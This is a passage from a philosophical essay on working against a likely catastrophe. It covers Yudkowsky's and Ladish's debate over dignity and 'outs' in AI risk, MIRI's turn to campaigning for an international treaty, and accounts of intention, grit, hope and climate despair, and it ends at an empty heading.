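He also thinks that plans in an untested field work far less often than they seem likely to. He would give a scheme that looked certain to succeed, even to him, perhaps a 50 per cent chance, and one that looked 40 per cent likely no chance at all. Some discount is sensible, since the first versions of new rockets usually fail, but he offers no evidence for one this large. His more practical objection is that desperate schemes take money and talent from work that could help in the world as it is. He expects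 that if anyone survives, it will be because people saw their situation accurately and were ready when something unexpectedly went right.

Commenters worried that playing to outs encourages the mistake he describes. A Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. A person who plays to the one out she can see may ruin several she has not noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and often working against each other.

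Ladish replies that people have to find a real out before they can play to it, and that searching may take most of their time. He also distinguishes betting on a comfortable improbability from working on something that any successful plan would need. If survival requires four independent things to go right, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 0.16 per cent. A researcher who raises one of them to 40 per cent doubles the total to 0.32 per cent. She has to believe only that humanity cannot survive without the one she is working on, and she can doubt that the other three will go right.

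She also has a sound reason to give hopeful possibilities a lot of attention. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity's prospects of survival are only 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that they are really 50 per cent. A project that adds one bit in either case raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points in the bad case and 16.7 in the good one. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16.7, or about 1.76 points, and about 95 per cent of that comes from the good case. She can therefore spend most of her time planning for the good case and still think it unlikely.

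Planning becomes wishful thinking when a planner stops weighting the hopeful case by its probability. Suppose the chance that alignment is easier than it looks is one in ten. Project A would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points if alignment is easy and do nothing if it is hard. Project B would raise it by one point either way. The expected gain is 0.5 points from A and 1 point from B, so she should choose B. If she assumes that alignment is easy, she will expect five points from A and one from B, and choose A.

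A would be the right choice if B added only 0.2 points, even though A would probably achieve nothing. But she should be ready to switch to B if evidence lowered the chance that alignment is easy below 4 per cent. Someone who has assumed that alignment is easy has no probability to revise, and will also overlook any harm A does if alignment is hard. If A lowered the chance of survival by one point in that case, it would be worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points, and doing nothing would be better.

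Ladish and Yudkowsky could both accept this reasoning, but they disagree about which attitude makes people more likely to follow it. Ladish worries that too few people will look for good plans, while Yudkowsky worries that people will believe in bad ones. Looking for outs seems the better habit until someone finds one, at which point Yudkowsky's warning is more useful.

### The case against desperate measures

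Yudkowsky argues that when catastrophe is almost certain, little can justify a wrong meant to prevent it, because the wrong will almost certainly fail to save anyone. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die might instead conclude that nothing is forbidden, since almost any harm could look like the lesser evil with eight billion lives at stake. Yudkowsky's argument is close to the success condition for harmful defence and war, though he applies it to lies as well as physical harm.

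Yudkowsky's main example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people see at once that robberies raise the costs of banking, damage trust and discredit the cause. Others count only the benefit to the poor and treat everything else as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. He tells the second group to stop calculating expected utility and ask themselves informally whether the act is good or bad. He thinks they will make fewer mistakes that way, because their ordinary moral sense already reflects harms that their calculations omit.

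He treats lying similarly. An AI safety group might exaggerate how much hope there is in order to keep people calm and attract donations. But if an unexpected opportunity arose, the group would need people to believe it, and they would no longer have a reason to. Good people's promises and warnings are useful to others only because good people do not usually lie.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky merely assumes that no unethical plan will work, and argued that people should adopt such a plan if it raised the probability of success by even one in 100,000. Counting only people now alive, that increase would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Another commenter replied that when effects are this small, people often misjudge even whether a plan helps or harms. This reply is strong because an attack on a laboratory might slow one project slightly but could also discredit a campaign for a treaty,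 and even a very small chance of that would cancel the benefit.

Yudkowsky's argument is weak because it depends on a prediction. He calls himself "relatively safe" to be around because he does not expect any extreme act to save the world, and he leaves room for an exception if one really would. He also admits that he failed to teach some of his admirers how he reasons about this. A reader could be dangerous if she accepts his estimate of the risk but trusts her own schemes more than he would. The rights of the people she would harm give her a better reason to stop, because they still count when a plan seems likely to work, though a large enough benefit might override them.

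Ladish relies on much the same prediction, that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to succeed. A commenter on his post granted that it would probably influence most readers for the better, but worried about the few it might mislead, since doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem. Yudkowsky had considered a similar risk in speaking plainly about doom, and decided that people were more likely to survive if they could talk about it openly, even if some panicked.

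### From technical research to a global halt

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. Soares, who led MIRI at the time, said that a new research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020.

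In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, explains that in 2023 it made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to that, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

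MIRI had changed its mind because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. In March 2023 *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt such a ban and had assumed the public didn't support it. Friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more sympathetic, and he decided that it would lack dignity not even to try.

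Bourgon wrote that the situation now looked "a little less bleak". He still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and would achieve more in the short term by persuading the companies' decision-makers than by hoping for regulation.

This is roughly how Yudkowsky had said hope would arrive if it came at all, from a direction nobody had planned for. But he had also written in 2022 that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because if one company stopped, another would carry on the work. An international halt would address that directly by binding every company. His pessimism about alignment may have been justified, but he underestimated how many people would take the danger seriously.

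Yudkowsky had called survival unattainable in the post, but the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves people the option of not building superintelligence. Bourgon says MIRI would still consider it an enormous tragedy if superintelligence were never developed. He says Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that people first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

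In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The following spring, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The same month, the podcast Clearer Thinking interviewed Bourgon for the episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

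In the July 2026 version of *An International Agreement*, the governance team answers that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today. The team acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Campaigners therefore have to persuade governments while the treaty would still work.

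## Expecting to fail and still trying

MIRI's staff kept campaigning for a treaty although their chief executive thought policy work would very probably fail. Yudkowsky carried on by aiming for dignity instead of survival. People who still aim for survival are trying to do something they do not expect to achieve. This can look confused. It can also look half-hearted, as if anyone who admits they will probably fail has already given up.

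### Four ways to accept failure

Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a small town, and the captain of the fire crew thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of losing it. People might say that she accepts failure if she does any of these things:

- *Believes it likely.* She thinks that the evidence supports the figure of 80 per cent.
- *Plans on it.* She takes the loss of the town as a premise in some of her decisions, and so evacuates the residents.
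- *Ceases to resist it.* She calls off the crew while there is still something they could do.
- *Consents to it.* She becomes willing for the town to burn, perhaps because most of the houses are holiday homes.

An exhausted captain may stop fighting the fire even though he still hates losing the town. A dying man who has accepted his death may continue treatment because his daughter wants him to.

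Believing and planning are harder to separate, because people usually plan on what they believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen contrasts belief, a feeling people do not choose, with acceptance, a policy they adopt. *Mind and Supermind* quotes his definition of accepting something as including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. A juror may be unable to help believing that the defendant is guilty, yet accept that he is not when deciding the verdict, because the prosecution has not proved its case.

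Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguishes this from pretending or merely supposing. When deciding whether to evacuate the town, the captain can assume that it will burn, and she can leave the question open when deciding where to send the hoses. Muñoz (2017) mentions a familiar rule that a person must believe whatever she takes for granted in deciding what to do. This rule seems to forbid the captain's assumption, but she could still order the evacuation under it, because she does believe that the town might burn.

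### Whether a serious person may accept failure

Someone who distrusts the captain's attitude could argue as follows:

1. A morally serious person does all she can to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Accepting failure weakens a person's efforts.
3. So a morally serious person does not accept failure.

If accepting failure means ceasing to resist it, the second premise is true by definition. The premise is usually also true if accepting failure means consenting to it, since a captain who no longer minds losing the town has lost her main reason to fight the fire. Hardly anyone would dispute the conclusion in either sense. But people are more likely to use the argument against someone who only believes that failure is likely, or who is preparing for it, and the second premise is much weaker in those cases.

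How hard it makes sense to try depends on how much trying improves the chance of success. Raising the chance of saving the town from 10 per cent to 20 is worth as much as raising it from 80 per cent to 90. The captain would have a reason to stop if she thought the crew's work would change nothing, or if it put them in too much danger, but a low chance of success does not mean that either is true.

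People sometimes mistake a bad forecast for proof that effort is useless. The philosopher Richard Holton discusses a similar confusion in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will* (2009). Some studies suggested that people who read texts supporting determinism, the doctrine that earlier causes fix everything that happens, became more likely to cheat. Holton argues that they mistook determinism for fatalism, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, and so lost confidence in their own efforts. A firefighter who hears that the town will probably burn could make the same mistake.

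The second premise is therefore true of some people who believe that failure is likely. That gives the captain a reason to be careful about how she tells her crew, but not to reject the forecast. Moral seriousness includes giving the stakes their due weight when deciding what to believe, and a captain who refused to believe bad news might leave the residents in their beds.

The first premise is also too strong. A captain who put every firefighter on the hoses and left nobody to evacuate the town would be doing all she could to prevent the catastrophe, but she would be reckless. Planning on failure takes some effort away from prevention, but a serious person may judge that the effort will do more good that way.

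### Intending what one does not expect to do

Elizabeth Anscombe begins *Intention* (1957) by distinguishing between expressing an intention and estimating one's chances. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is normally estimating her chances. But if a friend protests that she is not that bad at the subject, she can explain that she intends to fail. Later Anscombe mentions a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to.

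The man predicts that he will talk because of what he knows about pain and about himself, but he is determined not to because of what will happen to his friends if he does. Learning that most prisoners break within a day would strengthen his prediction without giving him any reason to want to talk, so he can clearly have both attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether his determination counts as an intention.

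Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, if the man really intends to stay silent, he believes that he will, which contradicts his prediction. Holton's lecture notes *Velleman on Intention* (2009) explain part of the appeal of such views. People use intentions to coordinate with one another, which would be hard if they did not generally believe that they would do what they intended. The man's friends cannot make plans that depend on his silence just because he is determined. That makes his intention less useful to them, but it could still be an intention.

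A video game example in Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* offers another way to describe people like him. An ambidextrous player shoots at two targets, one with each hand. He wins if he hits either one, but he knows the game makes it impossible to hit both. He shoots at both because that gives him the best chance of winning. If he has a 40 per cent chance of hitting each target, he expects to miss the left one and expects to miss the right one. But because he can't hit both, the two chances add up to an 80 per cent chance of winning.

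If he hits the left target, he does so intentionally. Bratman uses this against what he calls the Simple View, that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. Under the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit the left target and, since he was trying just as hard with his other hand, the right one too. But it is irrational to intend two things one knows cannot both happen, and the player is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player can hit a target intentionally without having intended to hit that one in particular.

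So a person can try for something, and achieve it intentionally, without strictly intending it. But the example does not imply that people cannot intend something they are unlikely to achieve. The player's two intentions would conflict because he cannot hit both targets, not because his odds are low. With one gun, one target and a 5 per cent chance, he would have no such conflict. Bratman denies that people must believe they will succeed to intend something.

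Holton thinks cases with several plans call for a new idea, the partial intention. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* sets out Holton's example in full. A man with overdue library books plans to return them on the way home from a seminar, but he knows he is all too likely to forget and cycle straight past. He therefore also carries his laptop so that he can renew the books online that evening. According to Holton, he partially intends to return them and partially intends to renew them. On this account, an intention is partial if the person also has an alternative intention that serves the same end. Partial intentions, like partial beliefs, do not all have to be possible together.

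Archer objects that Holton only describes the kind of case a theory of partial intentions should explain. He thinks it is enough to say that the man intends to try each plan. Carl Ginet, in his review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, also thinks ordinary intentions are enough, as long as they include the right conditions. On his view, the man intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he forgets. Archer argues against one version of this idea by treating "if he doesn't return them, he renews them" as logically equivalent to "he returns them or renews them". A man who already intends to return the books would then have no need to pack the laptop. But this relies on a logician's reading of "if". In ordinary life, someone who intends to do something if he forgets, and who thinks he may well forget, has an obvious reason to pack what he will need.

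Partial intentions do not help someone with only one plan, because Holton's definition requires an alternative. But he also argues that even a full intention requires at most that one regard success and failure as live possibilities. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of success can do that while expecting, in the ordinary sense, to fail.

Anscombe's man is in a different position if he is so certain he will talk that he no longer thinks silence is possible. In the abstract of *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), Holton concludes that the main relations between intention and belief are "normative and not essential". On that view, the man could still intend to stay silent, but he could be criticized for it. That criticism would be rather harsh, because he may be wrong about himself, and every hour of silence could help his friends even if he eventually talks.

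### Grit and self-deception

A person can also keep trying by remaining confident. In *Grit*, Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019) define grit as the capacity to persevere through setbacks, and observe that people often give up because they lose confidence that more effort will work. A graduate student whose papers keep being rejected may have plenty of willpower and still leave because she has come to think she lacks the ability. But if she stays confident despite the rejections, she could be deceiving herself.

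Berislav Marušić defends the most direct answer in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), which Morton and Paul discuss. He argues that someone who has sincerely resolved to do something that is up to him should believe he will do it, even if it is statistically unlikely. Someone who resolves to run a marathon can train harder because he knows that many people with the same resolution never finish. But he should not use that fact to predict whether he will finish, because that is up to him.

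Marušić defines an action as up to us if we will not fail as long as we try and keep trying. Morton and Paul reply that people who need grit can seldom know that their goals are up to them in this sense. A new doctoral student, for example, has never attempted anything so demanding and has yet to find out whether continued effort will be enough. The reply is even stronger for someone working against a catastrophe, who can try all her life and fail because of what other people do. Marušić's view might allow her to believe that she will keep working, but not that the work will succeed.

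Silence under torture may be closer to what Marušić has in mind, since the prisoner talks only if he stops trying to stay silent. But believing he will hold out could be dangerous. Suppose he can ask his friends before his arrest not to tell him where they live. Not knowing the addresses may not help him stay silent, and it protects his friends only if he talks. He has to use the evidence to predict his own behavior to see the point of asking, which Marušić tells him not to do.

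Morton and Paul argue that a committed person should still take evidence into account but may require more of it before she changes her mind. Evidence about a long project is usually inconclusive, they argue, so reasonable people can differ about how much they need before concluding that success is very unlikely. A person may have a standard that protects her from despairing too soon, as long as it is also acceptable for finding the truth. For example, a student who has not yet chosen a subject may rule out English after one disastrous paper, but once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to make her leave.

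Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks her project has a 30 per cent chance of success, and that she would do better to switch to another if the chance fell below 22 per cent. An uninvolved observer lowers his estimate to 25 per cent after one failed experiment, 20 after a second and 15 after a third. She changes her methods after each failure but keeps her estimate at 30 until the third, when she also lowers it to 15. He would have abandoned the project after the second failure, but she makes one more attempt.

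This differs from self-deception because she looks at all the evidence, keeps track of it and eventually changes her mind. Morton and Paul also exclude people who should not have started. If an adult has repeatedly tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable for him to expect to become one. The higher standard applies only to new evidence, and he already has conclusive evidence that he won't succeed.

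The weak point is that people do not usually choose these standards or notice themselves using them. The researcher could raise hers a little after every failure and still believe she was being reasonable. She would be safer if she wrote down beforehand which results would make her stop, and showed the list to somebody with no stake in the project. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a related problem, that Morton and Paul need to explain how a person's reasoning before committing fits with her reasoning afterwards. If one bad result would have put her off the project on Monday, it is odd that the same result should worry her much less on Wednesday because she committed herself on Tuesday.

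Cohen's idea of acceptance suggests that the researcher could keep going without changing her beliefs, by admitting that she will probably fail and taking success as a premise anyway. Morton and Paul reject this, saying that "one set of books is better than two". They compare it to treating a ladder as sound while believing that it isn't. Treating a ladder as possibly faulty while believing it sound is much more sensible, because a mistake means only a little unnecessary care. The captain's evacuation is cautious in the same way. Planning on failure is therefore much easier to justify than planning on success when the evidence is mixed.

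Morton and Paul allow that acting on an unlikely claim might be rational when being right matters far more than being wrong, which could be true of work to prevent a catastrophe. But someone in that position hardly needs to assume she will succeed, because even a small chance of success is reason enough to continue if nothing else she could do would be nearly as valuable. Morton and Paul also hold that a person can sincerely commit to a goal while believing only that success is possible.

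She may still need to give up a particular project. Morton and Paul think grit suits people who can fail without serious harm, such as most students at wealthy universities. A poor student who perseveres with a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay alert to early signs of failure. Someone working against a catastrophe is in a similar position if time is short and a failed project uses up money that others needed. She can also change projects and keep resisting the catastrophe. *Giving Up*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that people who try something, fail and abandon it learn things about their abilities that they could not have learned by reflection alone.

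### Preparing for failure

The fire captain has to divide her crew between preventing the disaster and reducing the loss if it comes. Suppose the fire would destroy 1,000 homes if it reached the town. An hour's work on a firebreak lowers the chance of that by one percentage point, which saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 homes in expectation. An hour spent soaking roofs cuts the loss by 2 per cent, or 20 homes, but only if the fire arrives. If *p* is the chance that it does, soaking roofs saves 20*p* homes in expectation, which is more than the firebreak saves when *p* is above 50 per cent.

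| Chance that the fire reaches the town | Homes saved by an hour on the firebreak | Homes saved by an hour on the roofs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 16 |

If the captain believes the firebreak has an 80 per cent chance of failing, she should send people to the roofs instead. Her pessimism changes what she does without making her do less. If she persuaded herself, to stay confident, that the chance of failure was only 40 per cent, she would choose the firebreak and save fewer homes.

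The 50 per cent figure comes from the assumed rates. If an hour of prevention lowers the chance of disaster, *p*, by *a*, and an hour of mitigation lowers the loss by a fraction *m*, mitigation is better when *p* is greater than *a*/*m*. Here that is 0.01/0.02, or one half. If soaking roofs cut the loss by only 1.25 per cent an hour, the chance of disaster would have to be above 80 per cent for mitigation to be better.

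When each hour on a task achieves as much as the one before, splitting the time evenly between the firebreak and the roofs is never the best plan. Suppose the crew has ten hours and the chance of disaster starts at 80 per cent. Spending all ten hours on the firebreak leaves an expected loss of 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 homes, spending them on the roofs leaves 0.8 × 800 = 640, and spending five on each leaves 0.75 × 900 = 675. Dividing the work makes sense when the first hours of a task achieve more than later ones, as they often do. If the first hour on the roofs cut the loss by 10 per cent, it would save 20 homes in expectation even when the chance of disaster was only 20 per cent, and the captain should spend that hour on the roofs before sending everyone to the firebreak.

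The calculation does not apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors whose losses anyone could reduce. The value of *m* is then zero, and prevention is better however likely the disaster is. Building a shelter that kept some people alive would count as helping to prevent extinction, because humanity would not be extinct. Preparing for failure is much more useful against catastrophes that some people would survive.

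Preparation can also make prevention less effective. The man with the overdue books may try less hard to remember them because he has his laptop with him. Soaking the roofs might likewise make the fire crew a little less careful. At an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the expected loss is 784 homes if the crew spends an hour on the roofs, compared with 790 if it spends the hour on the firebreak. That advantage disappears if carelessness raises the chance of the fire reaching the town by just over 0.6 percentage points.

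The prisoner's friends could face the same problem. If he is sure they will all move house as soon as the police arrest him, he has less reason to stay silent. They could agree with him in advance that they will need a full day to get away. He may still expect to break eventually, but he would have a good reason to hold out for that day.

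## Hope and despair as responses to likely catastrophe

On the standard account in philosophy, people hope for an outcome if they want it and believe it is possible but not certain. A prisoner who expects to talk under interrogation can therefore still hope that he won't, even if he thinks he has only one chance in a hundred of staying silent. On the same account, people despair if they want an outcome and believe it is improbable. The two definitions overlap, because an outcome can be both possible and improbable.

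### Wanting, believing and something more

Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* explains a problem for the standard account of hope, which Ariel Meirav raised in 2009. Suppose two campaigners want equally strongly to keep global warming below 2°C, and both put the chance at 5 per cent. One hopes that they will succeed, while the other despairs because the chance is so low. The standard account can't explain this difference, since they have the same desire and the same belief. More climate research might not change their attitudes, because they already agree on the odds.

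In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin explains the difference between hope and despair by how people treat the odds. A hopeful campaigner thinks a 5 per cent chance of success is good enough to justify giving the goal a place in her thoughts, feelings and plans. A despairing campaigner accepts the same figure but does not think it justifies any of this.

On the standard account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and think it possible. For Philip Pettit, hope in a fuller sense also involves acting as if the outcome might really come about. Dout and Obst, in *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping for a More Just Climate*, illustrate the difference with Maggie, who wants a more just climate future and thinks it possible but does nothing to bring it about. She hopes on the standard account but despairs on Pettit's. Jakob Huber, whose account Nguyen summarises, instead adds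 that a hopeful person can imagine a way to the outcome and regards it as a real possibility. Someone who cannot picture how the world would stop burning fossil fuels may despair of a target she knows is physically achievable.

Pettit's addition of action to the definition of hope, at least as Dout and Obst describe it, fits badly when there is nothing to do. A father waiting outside an operating theatre can hope intensely without being able to help. The addition also makes it trivial to say that hope leads people to act. Martin's account leaves that open, so it is more useful for asking whether hope motivates people.

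### McKinnon's argument against despair

Philosophers have argued about hope and despair most fully in climate ethics. In the 2014 article *Climate Change*, McKinnon considers people who understand how their emissions contribute to the problem and want it solved, but do not cut them because they have despaired of making a difference. They might say that nothing they do will matter, or that they are unable to do what would matter. She thinks both claims are unsound.

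If turning up one thermostat contributes nothing to climate change, the same is true of every other thermostat and every other individual act in history. But human acts caused climate change, so some of them must have contributed. A person in despair could reply that she meant only that her own contribution is too small to notice. McKinnon answers with an example from Shelly Kagan. A torture machine has a thousand switches, each of which increases the current by too little for the victim to feel. He feels no pain when every switch is off but is in agony when they are all on. If someone asks him after each switch whether he is in pain, his answer has to change at some point, so at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. McKinnon argues that anyone's emissions could likewise be the ones that make climate change noticeably worse.

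This shows that a person might make a difference, but not that she is likely to. Suppose the victim's pain rises in ten noticeable steps. A switch chosen at random then has a one in a hundred chance of causing a step. McKinnon uses "despair" both for judging success impossible and for judging it extremely improbable, so showing that success is possible does not refute everyone she calls despairing. A better reply is that small chances add up. If all thousand people leave their switches off, they spare the victim ten steps of pain, an average of a hundredth of a step each.

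McKinnon answers the claim of inability with David Estlund's account, on which a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Someone who cannot bring herself to sell her car may therefore still be able to sell it. Appealing to human nature does not help either. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who asks whether his inability to care about others excuses his selfishness. It does not, and it would excuse no one even if everyone shared it.

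McKinnon defends only the hope of making some difference to climate change, which a person could keep while despairing of the final outcome. She says that anyone who hopes to stop climate change single-handedly ought to despair of doing so.

She also thinks hope is useful. She compares a person cutting emissions to someone who has to jump a crevasse and is more likely to get across if she believes she can. The comparison has limits, because a jumper's confidence directly affects how well she jumps, but a tonne of carbon does the same damage whatever its emitter believes. Hope can help here only by making people more likely to cut their emissions, and finding out whether it does takes evidence as well as philosophical argument.

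### A duty to act in hope

Darrel Moellendorf is more concerned with political movements than with private emissions. His book *Mobilizing Hope*, which Lenzi reviews in *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future*, draws on the history of the American civil rights movement. Moellendorf thinks a mass movement needs a hopeful vision to overcome the self-interest that stops people from acting together. Dout and Obst report two further reasons why hope matters from his earlier work. People have to be willing to pursue just institutions when success is uncertain and the attempt may be dangerous, and they have little reason to demand such institutions if they doubt they could achieve them.

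Moellendorf says that hope requires "hope-makers", his term for evidence that makes hope reasonable, but does not require optimism. Lenzi objects that climate activists often treat the absence of such evidence as a reason to do more. He thinks courage and justified anger may also motivate them. People also disagree about what to hope for. Moellendorf relies on economic growth powered by clean energy, while some activists want economic growth in rich countries to stop. Hope may therefore help a movement without being essential to it, and one faction's hopeful vision may discourage another.

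Dout and Obst start from a remark that a listener made after one of them gave a talk. He did not worry about his emissions, he said, because "thinking about them is just too depressing". They turn this into an argument:

1. Thinking about climate change is a heavy psychological burden when injustice seems inevitable.
2. It is too much to ask people to take on this burden.
3. So morality cannot require any climate action that involves it.

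The argument would excuse people from recycling and signing petitions as well as from large sacrifices. Dout and Obst accept that the pain is real, but they deny that morality has to leave room for a life that ignores the crisis. They argue that when institutions fail, responsibility for justice falls back on citizens, and that the worse the failure, the more citizens have to do. They conclude that people have a duty to act in hope, meaning to act as they should if a better future were possible, even if they doubt that it will come. They do not claim that people have a duty to feel hopeful, partly because people may not be able to control their feelings.

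This is a good answer to someone who merely finds the subject unpleasant, since many duties are unpleasant. It is weaker against someone the subject makes ill. She can accept that citizens have this responsibility and still say that her illness excuses her, as it might from jury service.

The duty does not fall equally on everyone. Katie Stockdale, whom Dout and Obst discuss, doubts that hope is always practical for oppressed people, because their success often depends on what more powerful people choose to do. She quotes the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who thought that faith in equality under the law had become harmful to Black Americans. Dout and Obst reply that Bell rejected hope for a complete end to racism but still believed in struggling for smaller gains. Their example is the Black Panther Party's free breakfast programme, which began in 1969 and fed thousands of children a day at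 its peak. The American government made its own school breakfast programme permanent in 1975.

Dout and Obst think that oppressed people may do better to act in hope through projects like this, outside the usual political channels, and deserve less blame if they do not act. Privileged people have more influence over laws and lose less if they fail, so they have a stronger duty to press for political change. Dout and Obst suspect that privileged people often despair because believing that change is impossible excuses them from giving anything up. That must sometimes be true, but privileged people can also despair because they have read the evidence carefully.

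### Whether despair can fit the facts

Despair about the climate is common. Nguyen cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 children and young people in ten countries, in which 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change and about 44 per cent felt despair. The usual case for telling them to resist it depends on four claims:

1. Despair is fitting only if nothing one does can make a difference.
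2. People's efforts against climate change can make a difference.
3. Despair makes people give up.
4. People should avoid an attitude that makes them give up.

Nguyen accepts the second claim, which McKinnon argues for, but denies the first, which McKinnon relies on. On Nguyen's view, to despair is to see a situation as one in which people lack agency, much as to be angry is to see it as unjust, and climate change can undermine people's agency even when their acts have effects. A passenger who flies from Edinburgh to Berlin may contribute to floods in the Pacific long after she is dead, but she cannot know where or when. The number of people at risk is also too large for her to weigh against something as small as a slice of cheese. People can easily deceive themselves about what they are doing in these conditions, and governments and companies are failing too.

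Huber distinguishes episodic despair, which is temporary and leaves room for hope to return, from fundamental despair, a sense that nothing one does makes any difference. He accepts only episodic despair, because it can correct false hopes. For example, campaigners who stop believing in a temperature target may pay more attention to people whom warming already harms. Nguyen also defends fundamental despair, which is harder to justify. The facts may support despair over a particular target, but they don't show that nothing can be done. Scattered effects and failing governments make it harder to act well, but not impossible, and Nguyen grants that individual acts can matter.

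Nguyen also questions the fourth claim. Even if despair is counterproductive, someone who feels none may fail to appreciate how bad the situation is. Telling people to stay hopeful can then be what the philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls affective injustice, in which victims of a wrong must choose between the emotion that fits it and the behaviour that would help to end it. A climate scientist may have good reason to despair but have to hide it because politicians will ignore her if she sounds hysterical. The complaint is fair, especially on behalf of the young, who did not cause the problem. But unfair advice can still be right, and Nguyen allows that the need to act may matter more in the end.

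In *The Value of Climate Despair*, Menges and Altehenger (2025) focus more on despair over the harm itself and humanity's failure to prevent it than on despair over one's own powerlessness. People can feel it about a loss that has already happened, such as the floods that killed more than 200 people around Valencia in October 2024, or about one they expect. Menges and Altehenger imagine a woman on the Pacific atoll of Kiritimati who fears that rising seas will force her to leave. They argue that her despair is a particularly good way of recognising how much she stands to lose.

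Menges and Altehenger also think despair can give people time to reconsider their goals. Psychologists have found that sad people tend to deliberate longer and rely less on stereotypes, and Menges and Altehenger suggest despair works similarly, though they admit this is armchair thinking. Finally, despair expresses what a person cares about. A neighbour's visible distress over the climate may remind people of a problem they had stopped thinking about.

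Despair may not be the only response that can do these things. Grief also recognises a loss and expresses love for what is gone, and the woman on Kiritimati could grieve for her island while hoping that sea walls will save part of it. Menges and Altehenger claim only that despair is valuable in some respects, and they accept that a person may have stronger reasons to overcome it.

They deny the third claim, that despair always makes people give up. Nguyen doubts it too, and suggests that some of the Warsaw Ghetto fighters drew courage from despair. Nguyen also cites the Sioux leader Sitting Bull, whose people defeated General Custer's forces in 1876 although the United States was far stronger. The philosopher Jonathan Lear contrasts him with Plenty Coups, a leader of the neighbouring Crow nation, who had what Lear calls radical hope. Plenty Coups trusted that something good would follow the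 destruction of his people's way of life, though he could not imagine what. Nguyen admits not knowing what Sitting Bull felt, so the example illustrates how despair might lead to resistance but does not prove that it did.

### Expecting catastrophe and still acting

Pessimism is a belief about what will happen, so a person can be a pessimist without feeling despair. In *A Philosophical Case for Ecological Pessimism*, Svoboda defends the belief that ecological catastrophe is likely. He calls this a moral kind of pessimism because he expects people to fail to prevent a catastrophe they could have avoided. He thinks optimism is implausible given humanity's record, and dishonest because it obscures the damage people do. False hopes may also distract people from improvements they could still make.

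Svoboda argues that people who expect catastrophe should still reduce the damage, even if they cannot avert disaster, because doing so spares some of the victims unjust harm. According to Lenzi, McKinnon similarly argues that some options would still be morally better than others in a catastrophic future. Lenzi adds that every tenth of a degree of warming people avoid makes the world less dangerous. Svoboda also thinks a pessimist can live well by cultivating environmental virtues, much as the ancient Stoics treated philosophy as a way of life.

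On the standard account of hope, a pessimist who expects catastrophe can still hope to avoid it, since she may want to avoid it and think that doing so is unlikely but possible. McKinnon would say that she despairs if she thinks the chance of avoiding it is extremely small. Someone who hopes and someone who despairs could still agree about what to do, as Ladish and Yudkowsky largely did despite disagreeing over hope and dignity. But reducing the damage doesn't help if everyone dies, so a pessimist who expects extinction has to rely on the chance of preventing it.

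In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and he later came to fear that science and technology could destroy humanity. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking his book on neural networks offline, but decided that these steps were reflexive and that he should investigate the problem first.

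He believes that if science continues under its existing institutions, people will probably one day discover cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophic damage, and that artificial superintelligence would greatly speed this up. Because the forecast depends on those institutions staying as they are, he can work on changing them. He also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought it "quite premature" to despair that technical civilisations always destroy themselves.

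### What the evidence says about motivation

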